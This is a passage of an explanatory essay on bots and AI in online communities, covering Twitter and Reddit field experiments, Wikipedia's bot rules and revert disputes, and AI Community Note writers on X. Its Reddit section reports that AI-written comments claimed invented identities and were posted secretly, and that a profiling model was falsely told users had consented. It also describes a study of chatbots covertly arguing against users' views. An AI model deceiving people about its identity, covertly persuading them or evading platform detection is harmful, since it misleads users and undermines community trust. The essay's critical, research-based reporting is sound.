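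Even the positive results are fragile. The p-value for following was 0.05, and the team compared two groups of bots with the control group on five outcomes. With ten comparisons, chance alone often produces one result at that level. The figures of 0.75 and 0.69 also exclude assigned users who never received a reply. People who tweeted a keyword during those two weeks were probably more active at the time, and active users may follow more accounts of every kind. The researchers reweighted the groups by total tweets, likes, followers and accounts followed, but these totals don't measure activity during the two weeks. When they compared everyone as assigned, only the male bots clearly raised following and only the female bots clearly raised liking.

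The bots mostly affected users who already cared about politics. Askari and colleagues split the sample by whether more than five of a user's last 100 tweets had been political. Only the more political group liked more news. The increase in following was also larger in that group than in the whole sample, but it was statistically uncertain because the group was smaller (p = 0.11). There was no detectable change among the less political users, whom the researchers most wanted to reach. If bots like these have any lasting effect, they may widen the gap between people who follow public affairs and people who don't.

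The bots received only 241 replies, fewer than one for every hundred messages they sent. Female bots got 142 of these and male bots got 99. That gap is larger than chance would usually produce, unless the female bots sent many more messages. But it doesn't show that users liked the female bots better, because a reply can be a thank-you or an insult. The fact-checking bots drew far more reactions, although those included likes and deleted tweets.

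### Paid attention and unsolicited links

Bail's participants had agreed to follow a bot and had a financial reason to read its messages. It sent them roughly 700 over the month, while Askari's users received about two from accounts they didn't know. Even when offered money, about four in ten people declined to follow Bail's bot, and Bail and colleagues suspect that Twitter users might ignore opposing views if nobody paid them to look. Almost nobody responded to Askari's bots, which makes this more plausible. Bail's result is therefore evidence about how heavy exposure affects partisans, but it is a poor guide to what happens when a bot posts an opposing view in someone's replies.

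The messages differed as well. Readers are more likely to argue with a retweet from a senator of the other party than with a link to a newspaper's sports pages. Askari's team did not survey users' opinions, so nobody knows whether the links made anyone more or less polarized. A lack of political posting is weak evidence that there was no backfire, since people can resent a message without tweeting about it.

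The finding that a couple of such replies don't start people posting about politics would probably hold with a current model, although GPT-2 is far behind present models and Askari and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 might have produced stronger effects. GPT-2 wrote only the opening remark, while the link and the invitation were fixed text. For a reply to change how much someone posts about politics, that person must notice the link or the invitation, act on it, come across political stories as a result, and then care enough to write about them. A better opening remark helps only with the first of these steps.

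The results on following and liking are less certain. A clumsy opening remark may have led some readers to dismiss the whole reply as spam, and a current model would write fewer such remarks. It could also choose an article about the match the user was discussing, or talk to the people who wrote back. Askari's experiment didn't test any of this. But on X, Bär and colleagues found no sign that replies tailored by Llama 3 worked better than stock messages, so better writing may not be enough to overcome indifference to a stranger.

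### Later experiments that put news into the feed

Like the fact-check experiment, these two would be hard to repeat on X. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that independent researchers can't change how a closed platform works, and that its rules may forbid automated accounts even where the law allows them. Consent is also harder to get in large experiments. Bail's participants had agreed to take part, while Askari's could only opt out by sending a message, because the team thought mass consent requests would break Twitter's rules.

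The closest retest of Askari's idea with people used no bots. Stray and colleagues, who include Bail and members of Askari's team, recruited 9,386 people to install a browser extension that changed what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. One group of 1,444 got extra news posts from 95 reliable and politically varied outlets, matched to their interests, until news made up as much as 15 percent of the feed. They were shown much more news than the people in Askari's study, and it did not come from a stranger.

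Hostility between the parties fell by 0.044 standard deviations in that group compared with users whose feeds stayed the same. The effect is small but statistically significant, and the researchers had registered the outcome in advance. The extra news was meant to improve people's knowledge of current events but had no detectable effect on it. Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.068 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues suggest this may be because news can be upsetting or because the inserted posts displaced ones that people valued. Fewer than half of the 9,386 participants completed the final survey, though the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the groups.

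Another group in the same experiment offers a closer test of Bail's question. For 1,391 people, the extension replaced political posts with ones that broke party stereotypes, such as a liberal figure taking a conservative position, and filtered out outrage-bait and strongly partisan posts. The estimated effect was a small fall in hostility, too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so there was no sign of the backlash that Bail's retweets seem to have caused. The two studies differed in content, platform and measure of polarization, so the comparison is rough. Still, the result fits the suspicion that Republicans in 2017 were reacting to partisan voices more than to unfamiliar ideas.

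The position of news in a feed may matter as much as the amount. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, tested this on 13,835 simulated users, each played by GPT-4o-mini with an assigned age, gender and level of education. In an unchanged feed, news accounted for 1.1 percent of their likes, comments, reposts and follows. Replacing two of every 40 posts with news raised that share to 7.6 percent, and moving the two news posts to the top of the feed raised it to 40.8 percent. The simulated users gave most of their attention to the first three posts regardless of content, partly because a language model reads the whole feed as one text while a person scrolls. Li and colleagues therefore advise caution about the size of the effect, which no experiment with people has yet tested.

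## Moderators' bots on Reddit

Unlike the Twitter bots that corrected people or sent them news links uninvited, a bot on Reddit can have the approval of the people who run the discussion. Reddit consists of communities called subreddits, where volunteer moderators set the rules, remove posts that break them and can give a bot special powers. Members vote posts up or down, and a ranking algorithm uses the votes to determine which posts people see first.

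In late 2016, the moderators of r/worldnews, a subreddit for news from outside the United States with over 14 million subscribers, let a bot called CivilServant post at the top of some discussions. The bot asked readers to fact-check but did no fact-checking itself. Matias (2023) designed the experiment over several months of conversations with community leaders and describes it in *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news*. MIT's ethics committee had waived individual consent, so he asked the community for its agreement instead.

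### A pinned request for evidence

The moderators listed news sites that readers often reported as inaccurate or sensational, most of them tabloids such as the *Daily Mail*, the *Sun* and the *New York Post*. These sites supplied 2.4 percent of the 914 articles members submitted on an average day. Moderators removed more than half of the tabloid articles, but sometimes only after people had discussed them for hours.

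Whenever someone submitted an article from one of these sites, the software chose at random whether to do nothing or pin one of two comments above all the others. Both comments encouraged readers to research the story and post links to further evidence, and one also suggested voting down low-quality articles. The comments addressed everyone in the discussion and accused nobody of spreading falsehoods, so they gave the person who had shared the article less cause for embarrassment than a direct correction would.

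The main analysis covers 35,090 comments in 1,104 discussions between 7 December 2016 and 15 February 2017. Matias counted the comments that contained a link, excluding links to images and other Reddit pages. Both messages made comments more likely to include a link (p = 0.003 for the simple request and 0.032 for the one that mentioned voting). Articles from the listed sites received 494 comments a day, and he estimated that the request for evidence could lead 27 more of them a day to include a link. He didn't check whether the links led to good evidence.

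The estimate of 27 assumes that people write as many comments as before, but the averages differed a great deal:

| Pinned comment | Comments per discussion | Vote score | Position in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | Comparison group | Comparison group |
| Request for evidence | 12 | Lower | Up to 25 places lower (exploratory) |
| Request for evidence and downvotes | 22 | Lower | No detectable change |

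A discussion with 12 comments instead of 61 needs five times the share of comments with links to end up with the same number of them. The gain of 27 in 494 is 5.5 percentage points, which would be enough only if fewer than about 1.3 percent of comments contained links without the request. An early analysis by Matias put that figure at about 3.5 percent. So the request probably gave readers a shorter discussion with a higher proportion of evidence, and perhaps fewer links in total. A few very popular articles in the comparison group could also have produced much of the gap in comment numbers.

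### Could checking an article spread it?

Matias and the moderators had worried that the bot might spread dubious stories further. Ranking algorithms often treat activity as a sign of interest. If the bot persuaded dozens of readers to post evidence against a story, the extra comments might lead the algorithm to show it to more people, most of whom would see only the headline. Reddit had published part of its ranking code, which used votes and the age of a post. But the code was out of date, and experienced members suspected that comments also counted, or that busy discussions attracted more votes.

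Before the experiment, Matias registered a prediction that the request for evidence would push articles up the ranking and that the suggestion to downvote would weaken this effect. In the registered test, neither message made a detectable difference, compared with no message, to the highest position that articles reached in their first seven hours.

Matias suspected that the test had missed something because the articles competed with each other. If an article with a message falls, an article without one may rise into its place, and a simple comparison of the two groups ignores this. He then ran an exploratory analysis, which he had not planned in advance. The software had recorded the top 300 positions every four minutes, giving 105 snapshots of each article over seven hours. For each snapshot he fitted this equation:

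position = α + β₁ × evidence message + β₂ × evidence-and-downvote message + β₃ × permitted + β₄ × rivals with the first message + β₅ × rivals with the second message

Position runs from 0 for an article outside the top 300 to 300 for the one at the top. "Permitted" records whether moderators had left the article up, and the last two terms count the other articles in the list that carried a message. β₁ is the number of places the request for evidence moves an article up or down. It reached −25 soon after the first hour, and the effect then shrank. The first page of Reddit tends to show fewer than ten articles, so a fall of 25 places would hide an article from most readers.

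This is much weaker evidence than a successful registered test would have been, because Matias chose the method after the planned one had found nothing, and he had complete ranking data for only 516 articles. The figure of 25 places is also the largest of 105 estimates, and the largest of many noisy estimates usually overstates the true effect. The lower vote scores make a real fall more plausible, since votes feed into the ranking. But the message that mentioned downvotes also lowered the scores, with no detectable effect on position. The experiment gives no sign of the feared rise, but the fall in the rankings still needs to be tested with a method chosen in advance.

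### What the first report found

Matias had given the community some results much earlier, which Nieman Lab's *Reddit's /r/worldnews community used a series of nudges* (2017) describes. Across 840 articles, the request for evidence doubled the number of comments with links in a discussion and cut the article's score to 49.1 percent of what articles without a message received. The result for links is more favourable than the later averages suggest, probably because the two analyses cover different periods and use different models.

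The suggestion to downvote had no clear effect on scores in the 2017 report, although Matias found lower scores in the later analysis. He thought that some readers might have disliked being told how to vote and done the opposite, which psychologists call reactance. He could not test this because he could see only total scores, not individual votes.

The early data hint that the feared backfire occurred for a while. Reddit changed how it reported scores on 6 December 2016, nine days after the experiment began, and the 2023 analysis leaves out the days before the change. In those days, articles with the request for evidence scored about 11 times as high as articles without a message. Afterwards they scored only 38.5 percent as high. The early period includes only about 140 articles, and Reddit scores vary so widely that a few hits could produce a ratio like that. Members may also have needed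 time to get used to the bot. Still, a platform can change its ranking without warning, so moderators who adopt such a bot would be wise to keep leaving some discussions without it for comparison.

Matias measured links, votes and ranking positions, but did not ask readers whether they believed the tabloids less or whether the evidence they posted led to fights between political camps.

### Bots that explain rules and removals

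A bot can also help a discussion by telling people what the moderators expect. In September 2016 the bot CivilServant pinned the rules of r/science to randomly chosen discussions for 29 days. Matias published the study in a journal in 2019, but an earlier report to the community gave the main results. The data covered 2,214 discussions and 20,385 comments from newcomers. Matias counted a comment as following the rules if moderators left it up.

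Pinning the rules to the top of a discussion made a newcomer's comment 7.3 percentage points more likely to stay up. Newcomers also wrote 38 percent more comments. Moderators had more work, removing 36 percent more comments in ordinary discussions with the pinned rules. They could see which discussions had the rules at the top, so they may have judged comments there a little differently.

The pattern reversed in question-and-answer sessions with prominent scientists, where newcomers wrote about 65 percent fewer comments when the message was pinned. There were only 24 such sessions, and Matias hadn't planned to analyse them separately. The message there was longer and invited students and academics to display their expertise, which may have made other people feel that the session wasn't for them. A message's wording and setting may well matter more than whether a bot posts it.

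Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert analysed 32 million Reddit posts in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019). They found that explaining why a post was removed lowered the odds that moderators would remove the user's later posts, and that explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. The study was observational, but it gives moderators little reason to write routine explanations by hand.

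### An award from a bot or from a person

A newer experiment, *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026), directly compared an obvious bot with an apparent human. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave small symbolic awards to Reddit users who had written a post or comment on an uncontroversial subject. Awards contain no evidence or context, but unlike the fact-checking experiments on Twitter, the design isolates how people react to a bot that announces itself.

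The researchers ran two accounts. One looked like an ordinary user and greeted people with "Hi, Reddit stranger". The other wrote "I'm a bot, beep boop". Messages from each account praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the recipient had won a lottery. With a group that got no award, this made nine conditions, with about 270 of the 2,442 users in each.

Recipients were more likely to send a private thank-you message to the apparent human than to the bot. Awards didn't lead people to write more, whoever gave them. In the 12 hours after winning the bot's lottery, users wrote fewer contributions (p = 0.027) and fewer words (p = 0.009) than users who got nothing. Oda and colleagues describe this as a backfire, but they reported uncorrected p-values despite planning to correct for the number of comparisons. With eight kinds of award to compare with no award, the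 usual correction requires a p-value below about 0.006, so neither result would be statistically significant.

The clearest finding is therefore that people respond more readily to a person than to a bot. This gives anyone who wants a response a reason to hide the automation, which may be part of why researchers keep doing so. Oda and colleagues acknowledge that their own participants hadn't consented and that the human account was a mild deception.

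### Secret AI commenters in r/changemyview

A team from the University of Zurich went much further, without asking the moderators of r/changemyview. Members of the subreddit post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind, even in part. The subreddit has almost four million users, and its rules forbid undisclosed bots and AI-written comments.

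The team's unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the system worked from November 2024 to March 2025. The software first dropped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned the rest to three conditions. In the generic condition, LLMs received only the post. In the personalized condition, another LLM first processed the author's last 100 posts and comments and estimated their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the third condition, a model the team had trained on past delta-winning comments wrote in the community's style.

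For each post, the models wrote 16 candidate replies, and an LLM chose the winner in a knockout tournament. An account posted the winning reply, usually about 15 minutes after the original post. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content, so the accounts were not strictly bots.

The draft gives these results:

| Who wrote the comment | Share that won a delta | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
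| LLM, personalized | 18% | 13–25% |
| LLM, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| LLM, community style | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 3% | 2–3% |

The human rate comes from other people's direct replies to posts in the subreddit, not from a randomized comparison group, and most of those replies were not selected from 16 attempts as the AI replies were. The team also excluded posts that later disappeared, which left 478 of 1,061. If people who disliked an AI reply were more likely to delete their post, this exclusion inflated the AI rates. As a rough check, if none of the missing posts had earned a delta and the groups were equal in size, the three AI conditions together would have a rate of about 6.6 percent, still twice the human rate. The AI advantage is therefore probably real, though smaller than the table suggests.

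Awarding a delta is also a public courtesy, and the team could not check whether anyone still held the new view a week later. The comparison between the AI conditions is more reliable because the software assigned posts to them at random. Personalized comments did only about one percentage point better than generic ones, so there was no clear gain from profiling people.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. Three quarters appealed to outside sources such as laws or research reports, which made many of them look like reference material. But 43 percent also claimed a personal identity or experience, which an LLM cannot have. The archive doesn't show which condition each comment belonged to or how many deltas depended on an invented life story.

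A later experiment suggests that hidden persuasion is often much weaker than these rates imply. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers instructed some participants' chatbots to argue covertly against the participants' position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single open conversation about the policy. The Zurich accounts hid their identity but argued openly with people who had asked for counterarguments, so their success is little evidence of how well an AI could persuade someone who hasn't asked to debate.

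### Why the moderators and Reddit objected

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators informed the community on 26 April in an announcement reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025). They said they would have refused permission, and they pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the subreddit's discussions, without experimenting on anyone.

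The moderators also gave examples of the invented identities: a male victim of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quoted another account that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. According to the moderators, the team had told its ethics commission that it would use arguments based on values, then switched to personalized ones without consulting the commission again.

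The instructions to the profiling model were also deceptive. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that they told the model that the users had given informed consent, which none had, and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy.

The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The first point has some merit, because people may respond differently if they know they are debating an AI. The team behind the Twitter fact-checks had hidden its bots for a similar reason. But those bots didn't claim to have suffered abuse, and the Zurich researchers could have asked the moderators whether members would accept a period of undisclosed testing. The moderators would probably have said no, but that was a poor reason not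 to ask them.

The moderators also worried about the community itself. Sara Gilbert of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the subreddit could serve its purpose if they didn't. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes her and Casey Fiesler, an information scientist who called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Matias co-wrote *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments*, a statement condemning the experiment as unethical.

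### What followed

The university at first defended the work. Its ethics commission formally warned the principal investigator but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The university then told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish. It also said the commission had advised them beforehand to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but that advice wasn't binding. The commission now intends to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before the studies start.

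The researchers apologized and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The project began as a study of whether AI could reduce polarization in political debate, but the draft does not measure polarization.

In the draft, the researchers reported that users had never suggested that an AI might be writing the comments. They warned that networks of AI-run accounts could blend into online communities and urged platforms to get better at detecting them. But a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward, and only 13 were still active when the moderators published their list. Reddit has since refined its detection tools and, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025), is stepping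 up efforts to verify that users are human. Oda and colleagues encountered this stricter enforcement during their award experiment, when Reddit quietly restricted two of their "human" accounts six months after they had started.

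## Bots and AI on Wikipedia

Anyone who wants to run a bot on Wikipedia has to ask in public first, whereas the Zurich team asked nobody on r/changemyview before its accounts joined in. Volunteers write the encyclopedia and discuss each article on its talk page. Editors also have their own talk pages, where others can leave them messages. Bots edit the articles and post on both kinds of talk page. The English edition's rules matter most here because the other large editions generally model theirs on them.

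### How a bot gets permission

Wikipedia's bot policy defines a bot as a program that needs no further human decisions after it is launched. Its operator files a request that explains exactly what the bot will do and links to any discussion in which editors supported the task. The Bot Approvals Group, a committee of experienced volunteers, reviews the request, and other editors can comment. A group member usually allows a short trial, in which the operator watches the bot's edits and fixes its mistakes. If the trial goes well and editors want the task done, the group approves the request.

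Approval can take more than two months. The operator of CopyPatrolBot, which reports possible copyright violations, applied on 19 February 2024. According to *Bots/Requests for approval/CopyPatrolBot* (2024), a reviewer granted a 30-day trial on 13 March and was still prompting the operator for a response on 30 April. Simple and uncontroversial tasks can skip the trial.

Approval covers only the requested task, and a completely new task usually needs another approval. An editor quoted in the policy compares approval to a driving licence, saying that it doesn't entitle the operator to do harm and that the group can take it away. Administrators, who are editors with extra technical powers, can block any bot that runs without approval. The bot must have its own account, usually with "Bot" in the name, and the operator must repair any damage it does.

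Wikipedia's bot rules are strict because a bot can edit much faster than a person, and people check each of its edits less closely. Without special permission, a bot should make no more than 20 edits a minute. Unsupervised bots generally may not make changes that depend on context, including spelling corrections, presumably because a bot might "correct" an old spelling inside a quotation. Editors make an exception for undoing vandalism, where they have agreed to accept a certain rate of mistakes.

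A bot's operator must show that it is harmless and useful, but doesn't have to run an experiment like the one Matias ran on Reddit. Wikipedia's trials mainly check whether a bot works as intended, so a bot can pass and still post messages few people want.

### What bots add to articles and talk pages

Bots made about 15 percent of all edits across Wikipedia's language editions in 2014, according to *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016). In some small languages they made more than half. Much of this work, such as updating links between pages, is invisible to readers. Other bots undo vandalism and warn the person responsible on their talk page, greet newcomers, repair citations, or add banners to articles that need more sources.

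A bot's warning is an unsolicited reply, much like the Twitter fact-checks, but it comes from a labeled account with a human operator. Wikipedia's bot policy requires messages to be civil and informative, and operators must answer questions about them from their own accounts, not the bot's. Bots that deliver notices should preferably let people opt out.

Labelling bots doesn't solve every problem. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) cites earlier research on newcomers whose first contributions were undone by an anti-vandalism bot, and a study in which some newcomers did not know whether they were dealing with a person or a bot. Someone who has made an honest mistake may well take an automatic warning as the judgment of the whole community.

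### InternetArchiveBot's notices

When the link in a Wikipedia citation stops working, readers can no longer use it to check the claim. InternetArchiveBot looks for dead links and adds links to saved copies of the pages, mostly from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that preserves old versions of websites. *InternetArchiveBot 2*, a Wikipedia bot request for approval, allowed the bot to check links continuously across 5 million articles.

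For several years the bot also posted a notice on the talk page of each article it had repaired, under the heading "External links modified", with a list of the changes and a request that editors check them. Editors could use a small form to record that the repair was correct, that it was wrong, or that someone needed help with it. Human checks were useful because a saved copy may show an error message or a later version of the page, which a program can't always detect.

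Editors came to see the notices as clutter. In *Too much info posted on talk pages*, a complaint on Wikimedia Phabricator, where volunteers and developers track software problems, a user estimated how much time the notices would take up. If the bot made 100,000 edits and one person spent one minute on each notice, the total would be 100,000 minutes, or about 42 working weeks of 40 hours. The user proposed a single sentence saying that a link had gone down and the bot had replaced it with an archived copy, plus a link to more information.

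The reply was that the community had to decide what the notices contained, that a one-sentence notice wouldn't work when the bot had changed several links, and that rewriting the message system was not a high priority. The ticket was closed as invalid. That makes sense for a software bug tracker, but it left the complaint unanswered.

The user's calculation assumes that somebody reads each notice. Unread notices waste less time but catch no mistakes. Even when people do read them, the notices become less useful as the bot becomes more reliable. If one notice in 50 covered a bad repair and each took a minute to check, editors would spend 50 minutes for each bad link they found, and an editor who had found nothing wrong in the first 20 notices would have little reason to open the next one.

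Some notices were also inaccurate. Another user complained on Wikimedia Phabricator that the bot was announcing new archive links when it had only changed minor settings on links that already had them. The user doubted that such changes needed a message at all, since the editors who added the archive links had presumably already checked them.

Editors discussed the notices in a request for comment, Wikipedia's usual procedure for settling questions that affect many pages, and the bot stopped posting them in February 2018. It continued to repair links. Editors may delete the old notices, but roughly 959,000 pages, about 2 percent of all pages on English Wikipedia, still contain the form used in them.

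After the discussion, someone asked on Wikimedia Phabricator for a way to look up which links the bot had changed in a given article, so that a tool could replace the unsolicited notices. Editors would then have received the information only when they asked for it. This is sensible for routine repairs, but an editor who never thinks to look will never find the bad ones.

The case is unusual because almost everyone agreed that the work itself was useful, but editors objected to the messages about it. A talk page is meant for people to discuss an article, and on an obscure article a bot's notice might be the only thing there.

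### Did Wikipedia's bots fight each other?

The other well-known complaint about Wikipedia's bots is that they waste effort undoing each other's work. Tsvetkova and colleagues studied every edit in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 and counted reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change by restoring an earlier version of the page. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the ten years, while the average human editor reverted other humans 3 times.

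Bots edit far more than people do, so their higher count of reverts is less dramatic than it sounds. Tsvetkova and colleagues say it doesn't mean that bots fight more, and they found that reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans'. Their evidence of conflict comes more from the pattern of reverts over time within pairs of editors. One person often did most of the reverting in a human pair, while reverts between bots went back and forth more evenly, typically about a month apart, and could continue for years. The researchers concluded that bots on Wikipedia interact as unpredictably and inefficiently as people, probably because bot owners had no formal way of coordinating.

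Geiger and Halfaker doubted this. Both had volunteered on Wikipedia for more than ten years and knew of many bots whose approved job involved removing what other bots had added. They collected cases of one bot reverting another from seven language editions up to the end of 2016, then read the discussions and approval requests behind a selection of them.

One example comes from a pair of bots that Tsvetkova's team had mentioned in media interviews. It concerns the article on relations between Japan and the United States, whose title contains a dash. Wikipedia has many redirects, which are pages that send readers from an alternative title to the article. If someone renames the article, an old redirect may lead to a second redirect instead of to the article itself. Bots look for these chains and point the first page straight to the article. Here is what happened to the redirect at the title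 with an ordinary hyphen:

| When | What a person did | What a bot did | Where the redirect led afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Replaced the hyphen in the article's title with a longer dash | Nothing | Title with the longer dash |
| February 2009 | Added spaces around the dash | Xqbot updated the redirect | Title with spaces |
| Seven months later | Removed the spaces | DarknessBot updated the redirect | Title with the longer dash |

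DarknessBot's edit put the page back exactly as it was before Xqbot's, so a program that looks for reverts would record that DarknessBot had reverted Xqbot. But both bots were doing the same job with the same code, and each left the redirect pointing to the right place. The only disagreement was between people, about punctuation, and they were partly following a style guide that had changed in the meantime. The last renaming, in which a person deleted two spaces, led to this revert and, within a few minutes, 24 similar ones on other redirects.

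The largest apparent battle between bots was also a clean-up. Articles used to contain hidden links to the same article in other languages, and bots kept these up to date. Wikidata, a shared database, later made the links unnecessary. On 14 February 2013 the operator of a bot called Addbot asked for permission to remove them from English Wikipedia, and the Bot Approvals Group agreed within two days. Between 5 and 25 March, Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots, and the task finished without major objections. Tsvetkova and colleagues did not study this period, but their method would have counted these reverts as conflict.

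### What the revert counts can show

Geiger and Halfaker also looked for signs of conflict across the whole dataset. If two bots had opposite instructions, each would keep undoing the other on the same page. They therefore counted how often the same two bots reverted each other on the same article. For English Wikipedia the result was:

| Reverts between the same two bots on one article | Number of reverts | Share |
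|---|---|---|
| One, with no answer | 228,198 | 93.2% |
| Two | 13,012 | 5.3% |
| More than two | 3,583 | 1.5% |

The figures for all seven languages together were almost the same. They can be reconciled with the finding that bots answer each other's reverts more than people do, because the two teams counted different things. Tsvetkova's team followed pairs of bots over time, whereas Geiger and Halfaker looked at each article separately. Suppose two redirect bots work through the same thousand pages. On some pages the first bot edits before a renaming and the second reverts it afterwards, and on others the order is reversed. Across the whole encyclopedia the bots would seem to be reverting each other back and forth, although neither had ever answered a revert on the same page. Overlapping work of this kind probably explains much of the apparent conflict.

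Geiger and Halfaker's other measure, the time between an edit and its revert, is less convincing because a long delay can occur whether or not two bots are in conflict. The median on English Wikipedia was 138 days, and they argue that an edit undone after months or years is less likely to be part of a fight. That is true of people, but Tsvetkova and colleagues point out that bots work through articles systematically, so two bots with incompatible instructions could also take months to reach the same page.

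Geiger and Halfaker sorted the reverts by the bots' edit summaries and checked random samples by hand to verify the categories. Redirects and links between languages accounted for 95.8 percent of the reverts in articles. Other reverts came from bots that add a banner when an administrator locks a page and bots that remove it when the lock expires. If administrators lock a page often, this can look like a long edit war, though both bots are doing what editors want.

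An edit summary describes the job a bot was doing, so it can't always show whether two bots disagreed about how to do it. Two bots could both have "updated language links" while following different naming conventions, which Tsvetkova and colleagues suggested as the cause of much of the conflict. Approval by one edition's volunteers may not prevent such conflicts, since the links ran between editions with different rules. Reading individual cases is a better test, but Geiger and Halfaker could do that for only a small part of the data. They did find some genuine conflicts, including two in which the same two bots had each reverted the other 41 times on one article.

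Geiger and Halfaker, who were defending Wikipedia, had both worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs it, and Halfaker was still employed there. That possible conflict of interest deserves some weight, but they published their data and code, and the Japan example doesn't depend on trusting them, because anyone can read the page's history. They have the better argument on the main question, though the two teams disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Tsvetkova and colleagues had already written that the conflict they observed probably no longer happened, because the language links had moved to Wikidata. The number of reverts between bots in English Wikipedia articles fell from 99,694 in 2013 to 13,245 in 2016.

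### AI summaries and the people who were not asked

Large language models raise a harder problem than link repair because they write the kind of text that the bot rules bar software from writing unsupervised. In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation announced a two-week trial of AI-written summaries on the mobile site. Readers who opted in would have seen a short, simple summary, labeled as unverified, above the volunteers' text.

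The Foundation halted the trial after editors objected strongly. They feared that mistakes in the summaries would damage Wikipedia's reputation for reliability, and disliked having unreviewed text in the most prominent place on the page. The Foundation said it would not introduce summaries without involving editors. Its aim was reasonable, since many technical articles are hard for ordinary readers to follow. But the trial ended before it could show whether the summaries helped readers understand the articles or misled them, so it is evidence only of what editors will accept.

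The approval process for bots could not have settled the matter, because the bot policy doesn't cover formal work by the developers of MediaWiki, the software Wikipedia runs on. Geiger and Halfaker mention a study of German Wikipedia which found that bots and built-in features both turn rules into software, which makes the rules easier to enforce but harder to change. A bot's operator must show that editors agree before the bot starts, whereas editors had to object to the summaries after the Foundation had announced its plan.

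### Comments and edits written by AI

English Wikipedia has a separate rule for people who paste chatbot answers into talk pages, because they decide to post each message and so aren't running a bot. The talk-page guidelines allow editors to strike out or collapse comments that an LLM has obviously generated. Comments that someone wrote and then polished with an LLM are exempt, which matters to editors who aren't writing in their first language.

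The rule suits the way Wikipedia makes decisions. Editors are supposed to weigh arguments instead of counting votes, and they often need to ask what someone meant or which source supports a claim. A chatbot can produce a long argument in seconds, but answering it may take editors an hour, and the person who posted it may be unable to defend it. Like InternetArchiveBot's notices, such comments take little effort to post and a lot to read. The rule's weak point is the word "obviously", because a careful user can get an AI-written comment past other editors, while someone with a stiff, formal style may be suspected of using AI for text they wrote alone.

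Editors have been even stricter about articles. In March 2026, English Wikipedia adopted a rule against using LLMs to generate or rewrite articles, except to lightly copyedit one's own text or to translate.

AI agents, programs that use an LLM to carry out many steps without supervision, fall under the older bot rules. The policy defines an agent that edits without a person approving each change as a bot, so its operator needs approval for each task. In March 2026, editors needed no new rule to block an agent that had been writing articles without approval. Even before LLMs became common, the policy required approval for any large-scale automated creation of articles. When editors discussed what "large-scale" meant, no one opposed a suggestion that it meant more than 25 or 50 pages.

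The policy is less clear about an agent whose owner glances at each edit and clicks "publish". This counts as assisted editing if the person really makes the decision, but very fast editing may count as a bot's work even when a person does it. The Bot Approvals Group decides doubtful cases. Its members can see how fast an account edits, but not how carefully its owner reads each change.

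## How an AI-written Community Note reaches readers on X

On X, an automated account can propose hundreds of Community Notes a day, and volunteers judge each note separately, whereas Wikipedia's volunteers approve a bot before it starts editing. X calls these accounts AI note writers, or AI writers for short, and calls the volunteers who write and rate notes contributors. X announced the programme in July 2025, as Social Media Today reported, and the first AI writer joined that September.

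### From a request to a visible note

Suppose someone posts a video with the caption "Flooding in Valencia this morning", but the footage is six years old and from another country. A user who doubts it can tap "Request a Community Note", or ask X's chatbot a question in a reply, such as "@grok is this true?" Either action can put the post on a list that AI writers read. An AI writer looks for the original footage and proposes a note of up to 280 characters, which must include a link to a source.

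Contributors then rate the note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. Purple text on the rating form labels it as AI-written. About once an hour, X's software recalculates every note's score from all the ratings. A note's status is Needs More Ratings until it has enough support or opposition. If contributors reject it, the status becomes Currently Rated Not Helpful. If the note passes, X holds it back for 30 to 60 minutes, then gives it the status Currently Rated Helpful and shows it to everyone under the post.

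Later ratings can remove a visible note until its status locks two weeks after it was proposed. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports a median time to a verdict of about six hours for both AI and human notes.

### How ratings become a score

To find notes that both sides approve of, an approach known as bridging, X's main scoring program, Core, predicts how each contributor will rate each note:

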